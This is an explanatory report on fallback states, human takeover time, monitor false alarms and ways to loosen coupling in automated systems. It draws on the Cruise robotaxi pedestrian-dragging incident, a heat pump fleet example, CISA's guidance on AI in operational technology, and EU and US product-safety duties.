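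Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The taxi stopped dragging the woman because her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a check meant to detect mechanical problems. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent judges in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable, but Koopman cites a calculation from the same report in which braking at the moment she landed would have prevented it. By a rough estimate, the taxi had about 6.6 metres and needed about 4.2 to stop under hard braking, so it would have had to start braking within 0.3 seconds.

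The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the minimum. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged designers to make the vehicles pull over.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay still after such a collision (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each vehicle drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years, so the company should expect such a collision even though it would be very rare for any one car.

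*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have avoided the dragging. This is convincing for a car that has just hit somebody, but not for one stopped on a railway crossing, which should move without waiting. Waiting can also block traffic, as it did in the 2025 blackout, when Waymo's taxis stopped for confirmation and too many requested it at once.

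### What a fallback state must specify

A fallback state is the condition a system moves to when it can no longer operate normally. An action such as "stop" or "pull over" does not fully describe a fallback state, because an action that is safe in one situation can be deadly in another.

The specification first has to state which facts make the action safe and what the system should do if it cannot establish them. Koopman proposes that after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone under the vehicle. Cruise's software instead acted on its best guess about the impact. The heat pump should switch off if refrigerant is leaking, but not if the only problem is a missing price file.

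Shutting down a heat pump can serve as a fallback state only for a limited time. With the compressor off and 0°C outside, a house at 20°C takes about five and a half hours to cool to 16°C. At −12°C outside, a house that starts at 18°C takes only about an hour and three-quarters. A pump that shuts down because of a leak therefore has to send someone an estimate of how soon the house will need another source of heat, which depends on the weather.

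Finally, the designers have to work out what happens if every unit enters the fallback state at once. If a faulty update makes all 100,000 monitors switch to the thermostat on the 0°C evening, the load rises from 133 to 200 megawatts. The increase has to take at least seven minutes to stay within the earlier limit of 10 megawatts a minute. A random delay of up to ten minutes for each unit would achieve this, but it also delays the backup heat, so the switching temperature has to rise by about 0.1°C.

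Some actions have to happen immediately, such as stopping a pump with a real leak, so the maker can't protect the grid by delaying them. But the maker can make sure that no single message, update or lost connection can stop every pump.

### Whether a person can take over in time

A person can take over only if the system stays safe for longer than the person needs to notice the problem, understand it and act. The heat pump allows two hours for this, as the temperature falls from 17°C to 16°C. Uber's operator in Tempe looked up about one second before the impact. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Better staff would have made little difference to the dragging of the pedestrian, but they would have had a chance to intervene if the taxi had stayed still for half a minute.

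Remote staff can also connect to a vehicle before they understand what has happened. Koopman's timeline shows that Cruise's remote staff saw and heard the collision, yet the company's response team classed it as minor after 20 minutes and as major only after two hours. A clear internal message about the car dragging the pedestrian came more than six hours after the crash. The second video that the car sent showed the collision but ended before the dragging.

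People who seldom do a task by hand may also lose the skill. CISA and its partner agencies list this as a risk in their guidance on AI in operational technology, but give no measurements. There are some from medicine. At four endoscopy centres in Poland, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI to look for them, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as a change in the patients, but the drop is large enough to take seriously. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually in critical infrastructure, which would leave fewer people to step in.

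Too many false alarms can make even an accurate monitor useless to the staff who respond to it. Suppose the heat pump's monitor alerts the maker's staff whenever it classifies a room as dangerously cold. With hourly checks in 100,000 homes, it makes 2.4 million checks a day. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the staff receive 240 false alarms a day. If five homes are in danger that day, about 98% of the alarms are false, and handling the false ones at five minutes each takes 20 hours. The agencies therefore ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems, as well as checking the monitor's accuracy.

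Requiring two cold readings in a row would cut the false alarms to about one every six weeks if the errors were independent, but a thermometer in a draught will be wrong both times. The second check also adds an hour to the response, so the switching temperature would have to rise to 17.5°C.

The number of machines per operator matters most when several need help at once. Suppose each machine needs an operator's full attention 1% of the time, independently of the others. With 10 machines per operator, two or more need attention at once about 0.4% of the time. With 30 machines, this happens 3.6% of the time, more than eight times as often. A blackout or a bad update makes such overlaps far more likely because it can affect many machines at once.

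Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles at the time of the San Francisco blackout, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Cummings and Koopman both want to require additional permits for fleets above a certain size. Their proposal fits the earlier queue calculation, in which only the larger fleets jammed.

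### Ways to loosen the coupling and their costs

More slack in a system gives monitors and people more time to respond. Each way of adding slack has a drawback, and some weaken another protection.

Rate limits restrict how quickly a fleet can change what it is doing. The limit of 10 megawatts a minute protects the grid, but it also slows useful responses. If the grid operator urgently needed the pumps to shed their 133 megawatts, the full reduction would take more than 13 minutes.

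Staggered updates expose a few homes to a new version before the rest. If the maker starts with 1,000 homes, a fault that affects one home in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among them. A fault that occurs only at −12°C will not appear in October. Staggering also leaves the other homes with any known security flaw for longer, as with the banks' patches.

Running different designs in parallel protects against faults that identical copies share. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience from the nuclear industry, where shared software faults are the main common-cause concern in digital control systems. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about learned components and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. But the designs have to share one budget, and according to Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a summary of Sha's paper, dividing it can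 make a system either more or less reliable.

Suppose one well-funded controller gets a situation wrong 1% of the time, and three cheaper ones each get it wrong 3% of the time. If the cheaper controllers' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. But if a harder situation raises the error rates to 20% for the well-funded controller and 60% for each cheaper one, the vote is wrong about 65% of the time. Sha proposed spending the effort on one simple, reliable core that looks after the critical functions.

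One-way data flow lets measurements leave a plant without letting anything back in. CISA and its partners prefer arrangements that push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route into the equipment. However, nobody can send a repair or an update over the same link. Visiting 100,000 homes for an hour each to update or repair their heat pumps would take nearly 60 person-years. The method therefore suits a power station with its own engineers better than a household appliance.

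Network separation divides a network into zones and controls the connections between them, so that an intruder in the office network cannot easily reach the controllers. It requires extra equipment and people to manage the connections, and it slows maintenance. It can also delay data, which matters if a control loop depends on readings from another zone.

Practising manual operation keeps people and backups ready, but it reduces efficiency somewhat. The maker could run every home on the plain thermostat for one day a month, rotating through about 3,300 homes a day. If the thermostat uses 10% more electricity than the learned controller, the yearly bill rises by about a third of a percent. The maker would find failed backups while the learned controller is still available to take over.

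Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but according to one employee, staff abandoned it on the night of the crash because it was "too manually intensive". Koopman notes that the investigation reports don't mention anyone practicing crisis responses. If the plan was too much work to follow in an emergency, a rehearsal would probably have revealed it.

### The operational-technology guidance of December 2025

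In their guidance, CISA and its partners advise organisations that run critical infrastructure to consider first whether an established, simpler technology would do the job. They advise those that choose AI to test it away from live equipment, keep a list of every AI component and everything that relies on it, and log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and other machines.

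The agencies also recommend that operators set thresholds at which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and that emergency procedures cover how to bypass or replace the AI. They say a person should normally be involved when AI actively controls equipment, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They advise buyers to ask for contracts that let them switch AI features off and require the supplier to warn them if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice.

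The agencies' advice is sensible and fits the accidents described here, but it is voluntary, and they do not estimate how much any of it reduces risk. Adelard's report likewise gives the British regulator recommendations and a list of research still to do.

### Binding duties in the EU and the US

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. The Act's wider requirements for secure design and updates begin in December 2027.

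The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied to consumer products since December 2024. When makers assess a product's safety, they must consider cybersecurity and any functions that learn or evolve, unless a more specific EU law covers the risk. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

Duties in the United States depend more on the type of product. No general federal law requires a home appliance to have a fallback controller. But a maker must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. California has also required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020.

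Carmakers have to report safety defects to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and companies running automated vehicles also have to report certain crashes. Cruise's first reports on the San Francisco crash left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), the company agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of providing a false record to the regulator. The charge did not cover the design of the manoeuvre that dragged the pedestrian.
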